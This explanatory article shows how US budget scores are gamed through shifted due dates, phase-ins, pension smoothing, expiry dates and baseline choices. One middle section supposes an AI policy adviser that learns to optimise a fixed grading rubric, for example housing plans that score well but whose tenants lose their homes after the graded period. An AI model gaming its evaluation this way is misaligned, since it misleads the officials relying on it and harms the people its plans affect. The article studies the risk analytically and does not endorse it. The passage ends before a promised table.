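# How budget scores are gamed, and what that warns about scored AI advice

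## What does a budget score measure, and what is scored AI advice?

A budget score is an official estimate of how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and the deficit. The United States Congress gets one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, almost always before the vote, and several of its rules depend on the estimate. Scores exist so that lawmakers know what they are spending, but scores have also given lawmakers of both parties a reason to write provisions that improve the estimate without improving the government's finances. Policy advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have the same problem. If somebody grades the advice on a fixed list of criteria, the system or the officials using it may learn to meet those criteria and neglect whatever the list omits.

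### Who scores a bill, and against what

Most scores come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people that Congress founded in 1974 to avoid depending on the president's figures. CBO produces 600 to 800 cost estimates a year, according to its chief operating officer, Mark Hadley, in *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting* (2024). The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) produce the estimates for tax bills, and the law requires CBO to use them.

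The formal estimate comes after a committee has approved the bill, but CBO often gives the bill's authors preliminary figures in confidence while it is still a draft, so that they can revise it (*Answers to Questions for the Record*, CBO, 2026). The authors change the text, get a new figure and change the text again. Anyone who can test several versions with the scorekeeper will learn which wording scores well.

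Estimating a budget score involves a good deal of judgment. In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin gives the example of a universal preschool plan. Estimators had to guess which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children, and they combined those guesses into one figure, $109 billion over ten years. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. It publishes a single number because the budget rules require one.

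Every score is a difference between two projections. CBO first projects spending and revenue on the assumption that current laws stay as they are, expiry dates included. This is the current-law baseline. It then estimates how the bill would move the totals. Lynch and Gravelle (2023), in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, illustrate this with the tax cuts of 2017. The law set many of them to expire, so the baseline showed revenue rising afterwards, and a bill to continue them would score as adding to the deficit. (A current-policy baseline, which assumes that expiring policies continue, would make the same bill look almost free.)

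The baseline departs from current law in some cases. Congress has told CBO to assume that most spending programs costing more than $50 million a year will continue past their expiry dates. In the January 2025 baseline, food stamps alone accounted for $1.1 trillion of this assumed spending over 2026–2035. Extending food stamps without changes therefore scores as no new spending.

A score covers a period called the budget window, which has grown over time. According to Sarin, budget resolutions, the yearly plans in which Congress sets its totals, covered one year in the 1970s, three in the 1980s and often five from the 1990s. Ten years is now standard. For most bills, the ten-year score is the simple sum of the yearly changes. The first two bills in the table below follow examples in CBO's *Answer to a Question for the Record* (2022), and the third is invented.

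| Added to the deficit, $ million | Year 1 | Years 2–10, each | Ten-year score | Year 11 | Interest within ten years, unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A, all at once | 100 | 0 | **100** | 0 | 27 |
| Bill B, spread evenly | 10 | 10 | **100** | 0 | 15 |
| Bill C, just after the window | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 | 0 |

Bills A and B get the same score, although A leaves the government $12 million deeper in debt by the end of the decade. Bill C appears to cost nothing.

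### What a good score buys

CBO's estimates are advisory. The Budget Committees of the House and Senate decide whether a bill breaks a budget rule, and they generally rely on the scorekeepers' numbers. Members usually enforce the rules by raising a point of order, a floor objection that, if upheld, stops a bill or removes part of it. If no member objects, the rule has no effect. The Senate can also waive its main budget rules with 60 votes out of 100.

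Most bills effectively need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can hold them up by refusing to end debate. Reconciliation is a fast-track procedure for budget bills that limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass them. According to Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, this is the main reason the procedure has become so important. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, passed an evenly divided Senate without a single Republican vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 reconciliation bills between 1980 and February 2026, of which 24 became law. In June 2026 Senate Republicans turned to the procedure again to fund immigration agencies without Democratic support, as CBS News reported in *Senate holds "vote-a-rama" on ICE funding*.

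To use the fast track, a majority has to satisfy conditions that depend on scores. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that gives committees dollar targets. Then each provision has to survive the Byrd rule, which the Senate adopted in the mid-1980s after committees had begun to load reconciliation bills with unrelated business. Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 such items in a single bill. Under the rule, a senator can object to a provision if:

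- it changes neither spending nor revenue;
- it adds to the deficit while its committee is missing its target;
- it falls outside the committee's jurisdiction;
- its budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim;
- it adds to the deficit in any year after the window, and nothing else in the same title of the bill offsets the increase in that year;
- it changes Social Security.

According to CRS's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a CBO or JCT score is the usual proof that a provision has any budget effect. If an objection under the rule succeeds, the Senate strikes the offending words and keeps the rest of the bill. Even a provision with a large score can be excluded. In 2021 the rule kept a higher minimum wage out of a reconciliation bill because its budget effects were considered incidental, although CBO had estimated them at $64 billion over ten years.

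The other rule that gives scores their force is pay-as-you-go, or PAYGO, which requires Congress to offset new tax cuts and new mandatory spending (spending set by standing law, such as Medicare, rather than by yearly appropriations). Under the current version, a 2010 law, the White House budget office keeps two scorecards. It averages the cost of each new law over five years on one and over ten years on the other, generally using its own estimates rather than CBO's. If either scorecard shows a debit for the current fiscal year when a session of Congress ends, the president has 14 days to order largely across-the-board cuts in mandatory programs, according to CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards*.

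Congress has never let the cuts happen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. According to *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which argues for lower deficits, the laws passed in 2025 would have produced a first-year debit of $529 billion and cuts of up to $200 billion. Congress instead reset both scorecards to zero.

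Even so, a clause exempting a bill from the scorecards may itself break the Byrd rule, as CRS's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* points out, so a bare majority cannot count on putting one in its reconciliation bill. In 2025 the reset went into a government funding bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate. The main benefit of a good score is therefore that the majority doesn't have to rely on the minority party.

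### What the usual score leaves out

The headline number leaves out everything after year ten. A rule against raising the deficit needs some period over which to measure it, and Congress has settled on ten years. As Sarin points out, a program that costs money in year one and pays off in year eleven therefore scores the same as one that never pays off. But CBO sometimes looks twenty years ahead or more, and on request it can estimate the later savings from, say, a gene therapy that cures a costly disease.

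Budget scores also leave out benefits that are not federal money. Scorekeepers count payments to poor families as spending but do not count a resulting fall in child poverty. This follows from the job Congress gave them, which Hadley describes as attributing budgetary effects to bills so that budget rules can apply. Sarin, a former Treasury official who advocates more public investment, adds that lawmakers could ask for other measures but mostly don't. Sarin calls the result "essentially cost-benefit analysis without the benefit analysis" and thinks the omission tilts Congress against public investment. The description can be accurate even if the omission does not have that effect.

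Conventional scores account for people's reactions to a bill but hold the size of the economy fixed. If Congress raised the corporate tax rate and firms borrowed more to lower their tax bills, the score would include the lost revenue. If the same firms also invested and produced less, the score would leave out the revenue lost that way. Estimates that include such effects are called dynamic scores. One objection to them is that different models give different results. When JCT analysed a tax reform proposal in 2014, its estimates of the effect on the size of the economy ranged from 0.1 percent to 1.6 percent, depending on the model and the assumptions. Another objection is that estimators are short of time. Elmendorf (2015), a former director of CBO, favoured dynamic scores for major bills, but not where estimators lack the time or tools for careful work.

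Leaving these effects out can give a budget score the wrong sign. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) looked at a change in the number of high-skilled immigrants whom the law admits. The budget effect of the change in population, which conventional estimates exclude, was much larger than everything they include, and it had the opposite sign.

Interest on added debt is the strangest omission, because CBO could include it in most estimates with little extra effort. CBO's website offers a calculator for anyone who wants the figure. When a House bill proposed to make interest a standard part of many estimates, CBO (2024) found that complying would have no significant cost. CBO attributes the omission to "long-standing convention", which it links to the procedures Congress uses to enforce its budget rules. The Budget Committees would have to order CBO to include interest in scores used for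 enforcement.

### When is a provision a gimmick?

Drafters may be tempted to exploit omissions like these, but fitting a bill to its score is not in itself abuse. A spending limit is meant to make drafters trim their plans, so "gaming a score" needs a careful definition.

Senate Democrats started a dispute in 2014 when they proposed to pay for unemployment benefits by letting companies put less money into their pension funds for a few years. In Roll Call's *For Budgeting, Tough Accounting for 'Gimmicks'*, Ed Lorenzen, a senior adviser at CRFB, described a gimmick as something that makes a bill look fiscally responsible when it is not, either by hiding a cost or by producing savings that exist only on paper. He added that in most cases lawmakers propose such provisions only because they help to meet budget rules, and that they "would not be considered otherwise".

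That last phrase is a test of whether anybody would still want the provision if there were no score. If Congress ends a tax credit after two years because it wants firms to invest during a recession and not later, the end date passes the test. If the sponsors want the credit to last forever and add the same end date to shrink its ten-year cost, the date fails. The two bills could have the same wording and the same score, and differ only in why the date is there.

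This test alone is too broad. A real tax increase that pays for a new benefit may also be something nobody would have proposed without the budget rules, but the rules exist to produce such measures. Under both halves of Lorenzen's account, a provision games the score when it is in the bill to improve the score and the improvement on paper matches no improvement in the government's finances.

Scott Lilly of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected in the same article that gimmicks are often "in the eye of the beholder". He considered the spending caps of the day gimmicks too, because they postponed obligations that the government would eventually have to meet. Lilly is partly right, since motives are hard to prove and people call policies they dislike gimmicks. But whether anyone would want a provision if there were no budget scores is a question of fact, even when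 it is hard to answer.

### Scored AI advice

Scored AI advice means an AI system's policy recommendations, which people or software grade on set criteria before officials rely on them. For example, a city housing department might ask an AI system for plans to reduce homelessness. A second program would grade each plan on its five-year cost, its legal risk and the number of people it would house within twelve months, but not on whether those people would still have a home in year three. The director would read only the plans with the best grades.

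The score could be gamed in two ways. First, the AI system itself might optimise for the score. If its developers trained it on grades of this kind, or if it can see or infer the criteria while it writes, it may drift toward plans that quickly place people in housing they will soon lose, even though nobody asked for that. Second, officials might use the system to optimise for the score. They have already chosen a plan, and they repeatedly ask for the version that will grade best. The nearest parallel is the congressional drafter with a confidential preliminary estimate. Because the system is doing what its users want in this second case, training that fixes the first problem might not help.

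Lorenzen's question of whether the recommendation would look like this if nobody were grading it applies to both. It may be easier to answer for an AI system than for a senator, since one can repeat the request without the criteria and compare the results. This test works only if the system learned of the criteria from the request, because criteria it absorbed in training will shape the second answer too.

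Members of Congress have already asked for something close to the officials' instrument. After a hearing in November 2025, Representatives Glenn Grothman and Addison McDowell asked CBO about an AI platform that would give congressional offices informal, preliminary cost estimates. CBO replied that it had not yet considered building one, and named skills, money and the protection of confidential data as obstacles. Such a platform would not recommend proposals, only score them, but it could let a drafter try a hundred wordings in an afternoon. Today every trial takes up CBO's time, and CBO already gets more requests than it can handle.

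## How can moving money in time look like a saving?

Drafters can often improve a bill's ten-year score by changing a date. The score adds up the years inside the budget window, so a payment to the Treasury counts in full if it arrives on the window's last day, but not at all if it arrives a day later. Some provisions openly move a due date across the end of the window. Others work through the tax code over a decade or more and are more complicated.

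### Changing a due date

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 raised the limits on yearly appropriations for 2016 and 2017, and Congress wanted offsets inside a budget window that ended with fiscal year 2025. One offset came from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer that pays retirees, up to a limit, when a company's pension plan fails. Employers pay PBGC a yearly premium. For plans that follow the calendar year, the 2025 premium would have been due on October 15, 2025, two weeks after the next fiscal year began and too late to count. The act moved the due date to September 15 for that year's premiums only, according to PBGC's *Accelerated Premium Filing Due Dates for 2025 Plan Years Only*, so the payments fell inside the window.

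Collecting the pension premiums a month early put about $2.6 billion of savings inside the budget window and an equal cost in fiscal 2026, just outside it (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, *Five Gimmicks Only Budget Wonks Get*, 2015). The government actually gained one month's use of the money, worth about $9 million at 4 percent interest. Scorekeepers treat the premiums as negative spending, so the shift appears in CBO's *Estimate of Budgetary Effects of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2015) as a jump in spending savings from the pension provisions, from $425 million in 2024 to almost $3.3 billion in 2025.

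The new date seems to have had no other purpose. In its summary of the deal, reprinted in Budget Counsel's *Counsel Report on the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2018), the House Budget Committee called the policy justification "unclear" and suspected a gimmick. Segal, a benefits consultancy, wrote in its notice *2025 PBGC Premium Filing Is Due One Month Earlier* (2025) that Congress changed the date "solely to move 2025 premium revenues into a 10-year budget window".

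The American Academy of Actuaries' *PBGC Premium Due Date* (2025), a letter to the leaders of the House Budget Committee, asked for the old due date back to spare employers significant administrative burdens. By then, repealing the change would have scored as costing nothing over ten years, because fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 were both inside the window.

The 2015 act also rearranged some cuts to Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Automatic cuts, known as the sequester, were taking 2 percent off Medicare payments, and the act extended them for another year. That year would normally have run from February 2025 to January 2026, with its last four months outside the window. Congress instead squeezed the whole year's cuts into the first six months. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Playing By the (Budget) Rules* (2018) puts the amount brought forward at about $5 billion.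 (The PAYGO law disregards some shifts across the end of the window, but not spending cuts that Congress moves from year eleven to year ten.)

Congress had done this before. A 2013 law set the Medicare cut at 2.9 percent for the first half of 2023 and 1.11 percent for the second half, and a 2014 law set it at 4 percent and then zero for 2024. In each case the uneven year was the last in that law's window. By 2015 the window ended in 2025, and the new act restored a flat 2 percent for 2023 and 2024 and concentrated the cuts in early 2025.

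When a budget rule covers only one year, moving spending authority to the next year can look like a saving. Congress sets yearly limits on appropriations, and a cut to a mandatory program in an appropriations bill makes room for other spending under that year's limit. In the funding bill for fiscal 2017, lawmakers moved $8 billion of spending authority for the Crime Victims Fund from 2017 to 2018. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget found that this allowed $8 billion of new spending without reducing payments from the fund.

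The tax law of 2001 contains an even larger shift. One provision let companies pay their corporate tax later. The Joint Committee on Taxation's (2001) table for the final bill shows it losing $32.9 billion in fiscal 2001 and gaining the same amount in fiscal 2002. The provision had no net effect over ten years, but it lowered the law's apparent cost in 2002 from $70.7 billion to $37.8 billion, which helps if anyone judges the law by that year.

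### Starting slowly and paying late

Suppose a tax cut will cost $10 billion a year once it is fully in force. If it takes effect at once, it scores at $100 billion over ten years. If Congress phases it in by a tenth each year, it costs $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and so on, and scores at $55 billion. From year ten onward, the two versions cost the same.

The 2001 law phased in many of its tax cuts, and its treatment of the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, is the best-known example. The law lowered the top rate in steps, to 50 percent in 2002 and eventually to 45 percent in 2007. It raised the amount that heirs could receive tax-free from $1 million in 2002 to $3.5 million in 2009. Only for people who died in 2010 did it abolish the tax altogether. Heirs have at least nine months after a death to file, so the government usually receives the tax in the following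 year or later, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 8* explains. Most of the revenue lost by abolishing the tax in 2010 therefore fell in fiscal 2011, the last year of the window. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost of the estate and gift tax provisions year by year:

| Fiscal year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
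| Revenue lost, $ billion | 0.1 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 23.5 | **53.9** | **138.0** |

The final year accounts for 39 percent of the total. Ten years at the 2011 level would come to about $540 billion. That overstates what immediate abolition would have cost, since estates grow over time, but it gives a better idea of the size of the policy than $138 billion does. The law as a whole scored at $1,348.5 billion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget sees little tax justification for any of its phase-ins and credits them with keeping the total under $1.35 trillion. (Nearly all of the law was also due to expire at the end of 2010, which is a separate device.)

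It is harder to decide whether a phase-in is a gimmick than whether a new due date is. Congress may have good reasons to start slowly, such as giving people time to adjust. The early savings are also real, since the heirs of people who died in 2003 did pay estate tax. Under the two-part definition taken from Ed Lorenzen, a gimmick is there for the score, and the improvement exists only on paper. A phase-in can meet the first condition and fail the second. The ten-year figure for the estate tax was a fair estimate of the cost over those ten years, but it misled anyone who took it for the cost of having no estate tax.

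A bill can also spend early and save late. The 2013 budget deal placed $47 billion of its $85 billion in offsets in the last two years of the window. One of the offsets was a cut to military retirement benefits, which Congress soon repealed and replaced with an extension of the automatic cuts that fell even later. The 2015 deal followed the same pattern. According to the House Budget Committee's summary, it raises deficits by $61.2 billion over the first five years but lowers them by $1.5 billion over ten. CBO estimated that an early version would save $75.7 billion, not counting its appropriations increases, with $35.1 billion of that in 2025 alone.

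Some of those late savings were real, such as the proceeds of selling radio spectrum. But the government has to borrow until the money arrives, and the score leaves out the interest. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Deal Truly Offsets Only Half Its Cost* put the interest at $36 billion and the full cost of the deal at $154 billion, against $78 billion of offsets that it counted as genuine.

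### How pension smoothing raises revenue

In a traditional company pension, the employer promises each worker a fixed income in retirement. Federal law requires the employer to hold enough money in a pension fund to cover those promises. To check whether the fund has enough, someone has to work out what payments that may be decades away are worth today.

The value today of a future payment depends on an interest rate called the discount rate. One dollar due in a year is worth about 96 cents now at 4 percent and 94 cents at 6 percent. Cole, in *The Highway Bill “Pension Gimmick”*, uses these figures to show that a higher rate makes a promise look cheaper. The difference grows over longer periods, so a promise to pay $100 million in twenty years is worth $45.6 million today at 4 percent but only $31.2 million at 6 percent.

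Under a 2006 law, companies discounted future pension payments at rates taken from the corporate bond market. They used one rate for payments due in the next five years, another for the fifteen years after that and a third for everything later. When bond rates fell after the 2008 financial crisis, the measured value of pension promises rose, although the promises hadn't changed, and companies had to put more money into their funds.

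The 2012 highway law, MAP-21, gave them relief by keeping each discount rate within a "corridor" around its own average over the previous 25 years. For 2012, the rate had to be between 90 and 110 percent of that average. Market rates were far below the average, so only the lower limit had any effect.

An invented pension plan holds $35 million and owes $100 million in twenty years. The market interest rate is 4 percent, and the 25-year average is 6 percent. At the market rate, the debt is worth $45.6 million today, so the plan is more than $10 million short. The corridor raises the discount rate to 5.4 percent (90 percent of 6), which lowers the debt's value to $34.9 million. The plan no longer shows a shortfall, so the company doesn't have to contribute anything.

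Pension contributions are tax-deductible, so a company that contributes less has a smaller deduction. The Joint Committee on Taxation assumes that the company keeps the money as taxable profit, which raises tax receipts. But the company still owes its retirees $100 million. If the fund earns only the market rate of 4 percent, its $35 million will grow to about $77 million in twenty years, and the company will have to contribute the rest. Those later contributions are also deductible, so they reduce tax receipts. Because companies make up pension shortfalls slowly, much of that reduction comes after the budget window ends.

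Underfunding also improves the score because PBGC charges underfunded plans extra premiums, which were $30 for every $1,000 of underfunding in 2016. When companies contribute less, their plans become more underfunded and they owe PBGC more. Budget Counsel lists these additional premiums among the expected effects of the 2015 extension.

### The same offset, used again

Congress had the basic idea before the corridor existed. In 2010 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reverse, for six months, a cut in Medicare's payments to doctors, at a cost of a little over $6 billion. Letting companies postpone pension contributions was to cover about $2 billion of that. The economist Donald Marron thought it strange that lawmakers could pay for spending by letting companies underfund their workers' pensions. His *Gaming the Budget Window* puts the provision's gain at about $6 billion through 2016,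 followed by a loss of $4 billion in the rest of the window and about $2 billion more after it.

Congress adopted the corridor, which came to be known as pension smoothing, in 2012. CBO (2012) listed the new rule on interest rates among the provisions of a highway law that it expected to reduce deficits by $16.3 billion. Under the original rule, the relief would have faded as the corridor widened by five percentage points a year, reaching 30 percent on either side of the average in 2016. In the invented plan, the discount rate would then have dropped to 4.2 percent, close to the market rate, and most of the shortfall would have reappeared.

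Lawmakers soon wanted to use the provision again. In October 2013 some proposed extending it to pay for repealing a tax on medical devices. In early 2014 Senate Democrats proposed extending it to pay for unemployment benefits, the plan that started the argument over the word "gimmick". Neither proposal passed. In the summer of 2014 the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads and public transport mainly out of fuel taxes, was within weeks of running out of money, and an extension to help fund it became law. That extension kept the corridor at 10 percent through 2017. The budget deal of 2015 kept it there longer, and a late amendment added one more year, to 2020.

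The estimates for these provisions have a common shape:

| $ billion | Early gain | Later loss inside the window | Ten-year score | Loss after the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 bill on doctors' pay | 6 | 4 | **2** | about 2 |
| January 2014 proposal on unemployment benefits | 16 | over 13 | **under 3** | no figure |
| 2014 highway law | 19 | almost 13 | **6.4** | at least 7 |
| 2015 budget deal, before the late amendment | 6.4 | 1.2 | **5.1** | about 5 |

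The figures for the unemployment proposal come from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Pension Smoothing Is Not the Solution to the Highway Trust Fund*, which projected that the total would shrink further after the tenth year. The 2014 highway law is the clearest case. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, receipts rose by $19 billion in the first seven years of the estimate and fell by almost $13 billion in the next four. The net gain of $6.4 billion all went to the Highway Trust Fund. The committee expected at least another $7 billion of losses in the following years, which would more than cancel the gain.

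For the 2015 deal, CBO showed pension revenue peaking in 2020 and 2021 and turning negative in 2024. The last column of the table uses a rough estimate from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Deal Takes 20 Years to Offset Its Cost*, which has the provision saving about $5 billion in its first decade, losing about $5 billion in its second and ending at zero. (For the final text the same organisation had earlier counted $8 billion of ten-year savings.)

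Few people outside Congress defended pension smoothing. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Pension Smoothing Does Not Reduce the Deficit* collected objections from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and several newspapers. Congress also knew about the problem. The House Budget Committee's summary of the 2015 deal explained how smoothing worked, noted its use in the two highway bills and ended, "This is a budget gimmick." The House still passed the deal, and the House Budget Committee Democrats (2015) described it as more than paying for itself, thanks in part to "greater efficiency in federal health and pension programs". Smoothing remained just as useful as an offset after it was exposed, because it still counted in the score.

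### Why the true gain is close to nil

Suppose a company skips a $100 pension contribution in year 1 and makes it up eleven years later. The corporate tax rate is 35 percent, as it was when Congress passed these laws, and the interest rate is 4 percent.

In year 1 the company loses a $100 deduction and pays $35 more in tax. The $100 would have earned interest in the pension fund, so by year 12 the company has to put in about $154 to catch up:

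$$100 \times 1.04^{11} \approx 154$$

The deduction for that larger contribution lowers the company's tax by 35 percent of $154, or about $54. At 4 percent interest, $54 in eleven years is worth $35 today. The government has in effect borrowed $35 from the company at 4 percent, so it has gained nothing, but the score counts the loan as income.

A different delay shows how much depends on the edge of the window:

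| $100 contribution skipped in year 1 | Tax gained in year 1 | Make-up contribution | Tax lost then | Ten-year score | True gain, in year-1 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made up in year 10 | 35 | 142 | 50 | **−15** | 0 |
| Made up in year 12 | 35 | 154 | 54 | **+35** | 0 |

Both versions leave the government no better or worse off, yet one scores as a loss and the other as a gain. The first score is wrong because it adds dollars from different years as if they were equal. The second does this too, but its much larger error is leaving out the repayment, which comes after the scoring cutoff. The city housing department in the earlier example had a similar cutoff at twelve months, so a plan that loses its tenants in month thirteen gets full marks.

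The result of zero assumes constant tax and interest rates, but the 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. At the new rate, the $154 contribution in year 12 would save the company only $32 in tax, and the government would gain about $14 in year-1 dollars. The Treasury therefore gained when companies skipped contributions before the cut and made them up afterwards. But in 2012 and 2014, estimators had no reason to expect the cut.

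### Pensions, the insurer and the case for relief

Besides changing tax receipts, smoothing leaves pension funds with less money for some years. If a company goes bankrupt in that time, it may never make the missing contributions, and PBGC takes over the plan. Some retirees then get less than their employer promised, because the insurance has limits, and taxpayers may have to help if PBGC runs short. CBO (2014) wrote in its estimate that it expected the highway bill to increase underfunding, but the official total did not include the harm to retirees, whose losses are not part of the federal budget. Many of PBGC's extra losses would also come too late to count, as Marron pointed out about the 2010 bill.

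PBGC's deficit forecast only weakly supports the Bipartisan Policy Center's warning. The Center cited a forecast deficit of $58 billion in 2023, but $50 billion of that was in the separate insurance program for multiemployer plans, which groups of companies run together with unions. Smoothing applied only to single-employer plans, for which the forecast deficit was $8 billion. Still, a company that puts less into its pension fund leaves the insurer more exposed.

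Employers had a reasonable argument for relief. Bond rates had collapsed in a crisis, and the funding rules required larger contributions when many companies were short of cash. A pension plan pays out over decades, so it may make little sense to value its promised benefits at the lowest rates in a generation and then make the company close the gap quickly. If rates recover, much of the shortfall disappears without any contribution. Cole, who opposed the 2014 extension, acknowledged that actuaries disagree about the right discount rate and that other parts of pension law use different ones. The Bipartisan Policy Center also conceded that the funding assumptions might need to be reviewed.

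This argument fits the 2012 law best, since that law gave companies a few years to adjust and then let the corridor widen. It fits the two extensions less well, because Congress needed offsets both times and postponed the widening, once in a highway bill and once in a deal on appropriations. Cole concluded that by 2014 lawmakers no longer had pensioners' interests in mind, and that people who care about interest rate corridors should settle the question. A pension committee might still have chosen a 25-year average on its merits, and the score would have been the same.

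Corporate pension funds are now well funded. In December 2025 the 100 largest corporate plans held 108.1 percent of what they needed, according to a figure from the consultancy Milliman that the trade magazine Plansponsor published alongside Keefe's *Incredible Shrinking DBs*. PBGC went from a deficit of $79.4 billion in 2016 to a surplus of $64.9 billion in 2025, according to Legis1's report on a CRS study. That surplus appears to combine both insurance programs, and Congress gave troubled multiemployer plans federal aid in 2021, so it is a poor guide to the effect of smoothing.

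The Milliman figure is more relevant, because it covers companies of the kind that could use the relief. The widespread failures that critics feared have not happened among the largest plans. Plansponsor attributes the recent strength of corporate plans to higher interest rates and good stock market returns, which is roughly what employers had hoped for when they asked for time. This strength doesn't show that delay was safe, since companies that went bankrupt before rates recovered could not make up the contributions they had skipped. Measuring the harm would require comparing plans whose sponsors used the relief with similar plans whose sponsors kept contributing, including the plans that failed.

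## How do expiry dates and the choice of baseline lower a bill's score?

Congress can also lower a bill's score by setting a date when part of it expires. Suppose a budget resolution allows $500 billion of tax cuts over ten years. Congress could cut taxes by $50 billion a year permanently, or by $100 billion a year for five years. Both versions score at $500 billion. The second gives taxpayers twice as much each year while it lasts, and if a later Congress renews it for the other five years, it will cost $1 trillion over the decade.

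Scorekeepers can't correct for this, even when the sponsors say openly that they will renew the cut, because the current-law baseline assumes a tax provision will end on the date written in the statute. One argument for this rule is that anyone can read a date in a statute, whereas a forecast of what a future Congress will do depends on who makes it. *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process* (Kysar 2018) concludes that current law is probably the safer standard for enforcing budget rules because it leaves the parties less to argue about, although it often predicts the future badly.

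The economist Auerbach (2006), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, attributes the appeal of sunsets, or expiry dates, to the budget window's abrupt cutoff. Lawmakers who want to cut taxes under a ten-year limit will pack the cuts into fewer years. Auerbach argues that a better window would remove this incentive, and everyone could then assume that temporary provisions were meant to be temporary. This explains why sunsets appeal to lawmakers, but not why Congress began using them on a large scale only in 2001.

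### From the Byrd rule to the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003

In the 1990s, expiry dates, or sunsets, applied mostly to a group of minor tax breaks known as the extenders, such as a credit for research spending. Congress renewed them whenever they ran out. Gale and Orszag (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, tracked what it would cost to extend every expiring tax provision. As of January 1992, extending them all would have raised $9 billion in the fifth year, because some were tax increases. As of January 2002, it would have lost $297 billion in the tenth year.

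Congress created reconciliation, a fast-track procedure, to make unpopular votes easier, and through the 1980s used it to reduce deficits. In 1999 Republicans used it for a tax cut without offsets, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed it. But the Byrd rule barred provisions that would add to deficits after the budget window. Congress had added that part of the rule in 1987 because it was worried about bills that cut the deficit at first and raised it later, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule*. The rule therefore blocked permanent tax cuts without offsets but allowed temporary ones.

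The 1999 bill ended its tax cuts in 2009, as the Byrd rule required, but included a clause to restore them afterwards. An objection under the rule removed the clause and left the end date in place, as Kysar recounts. President Clinton then vetoed the bill.

Two years later, in 2001, a bill that used the same method became law. Its tax cuts were to expire at the end of 2010, nine months before the ten-year window closed. The Byrd rule didn't require them to expire that early. Gale and Orszag say the early date served partly to fit more tax cuts under the ten-year limit of $1.35 trillion. They estimate that continuing the expiring provisions would have cost the government $131 billion in fiscal 2011 alone, enough to push the law well over the limit.

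A few centrist senators insisted on an even tighter limit of $350 billion for the tax cuts of 2003. Congress met it by setting a larger child credit and several other breaks to expire after 2004, and lower tax rates on dividends and capital gains to expire after 2008. Extending everything would have raised the cost to $1.09 trillion, more than three times the official figure. House Speaker Dennis Hastert said just after the House vote that the package "could end up being a trillion-dollar bill, because this stuff is extendable."

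Hastert's remark makes the 2003 law unusually easy to classify as a gimmick under Ed Lorenzen's definition. The people who wrote the end dates included them to lower the bill's score and hoped that the savings would never happen.

Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, said the end dates were necessary because the bill had to fit an artificial limit. Gale and Orszag call this kind of claim disingenuous. The president and his allies could have used the ordinary procedure, where the $350 billion limit would not have applied, or found 60 votes to waive the Byrd rule. They chose the fast track because support for the cuts was thin. The Byrd rule made end dates attractive only when combined with a majority too small to pass the cuts any other way.

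### The 2017 tax law

By 2017 Republicans wanted to change the whole tax system, and an expiry date suited that goal less well. Firms plan their investments years ahead and might hardly respond to a corporate tax cut that would soon end. A temporary cut in the corporate rate could also break the Byrd rule, even if it ended early. JCT estimated that cutting the rate to 20 percent for only three years would still lose revenue after the ten-year window, because companies would report more of their profits in the low-tax years, leaving less to tax later.

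According to Kysar, Republicans considered getting around the problem by lengthening the window to twenty or thirty years, so that the sunset would be far away, or by measuring the bill against a current-policy baseline. They instead kept the ten-year window and the usual baseline, made the corporate rate cut permanent and put end dates on most of the provisions for individuals.

The individual provisions expired after 2025, two years before the window closed. As in 2001, the early expiry helped keep the bill within its ten-year limit, which this time was $1.5 trillion. Extending them to the end of the window would have cost roughly another $240 billion.

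The current-policy baseline still affected the size of the law. Republicans reached the $1.5 trillion limit partly by arguing that $500 billion of it only continued existing tax breaks, and some senators who worried about deficits cited this as a reason to vote yes. Kysar warned in 2018 that the next step might be to use such a baseline officially to make the expiring tax cuts permanent through reconciliation.

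### A Democratic version in 2021

Democrats used short-lived programs the same way. The Build Back Better bill, which the House passed in November 2021, would have continued a larger child tax credit for one year and paid for child care and preschool for six. Its sponsors wanted all of these to last. CBO estimated that the bill would add about $0.2 trillion to deficits over ten years as written, and $3.0 trillion if its main temporary policies were made permanent.

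Senator Lindsey Graham was one of the Republicans who asked for the second estimate. The bill died in the Senate, where Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, had complained that the temporary programs hid its real cost. The episode shows that a sunset can lower a bill's score and still fail politically, and that the method is as useful for spending as for tax cuts.

### How the costs disappear between two baselines

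If Congress renews a temporary tax cut and the scorekeepers use the same baseline as before, they count the cost of the later years at renewal. That cost is left out of the scores only if somebody changes the baseline between the first law and the renewal. The table adapts an example of Kysar's in which Congress passes a tax cut of $100 billion for one year and then extends it for nine more.

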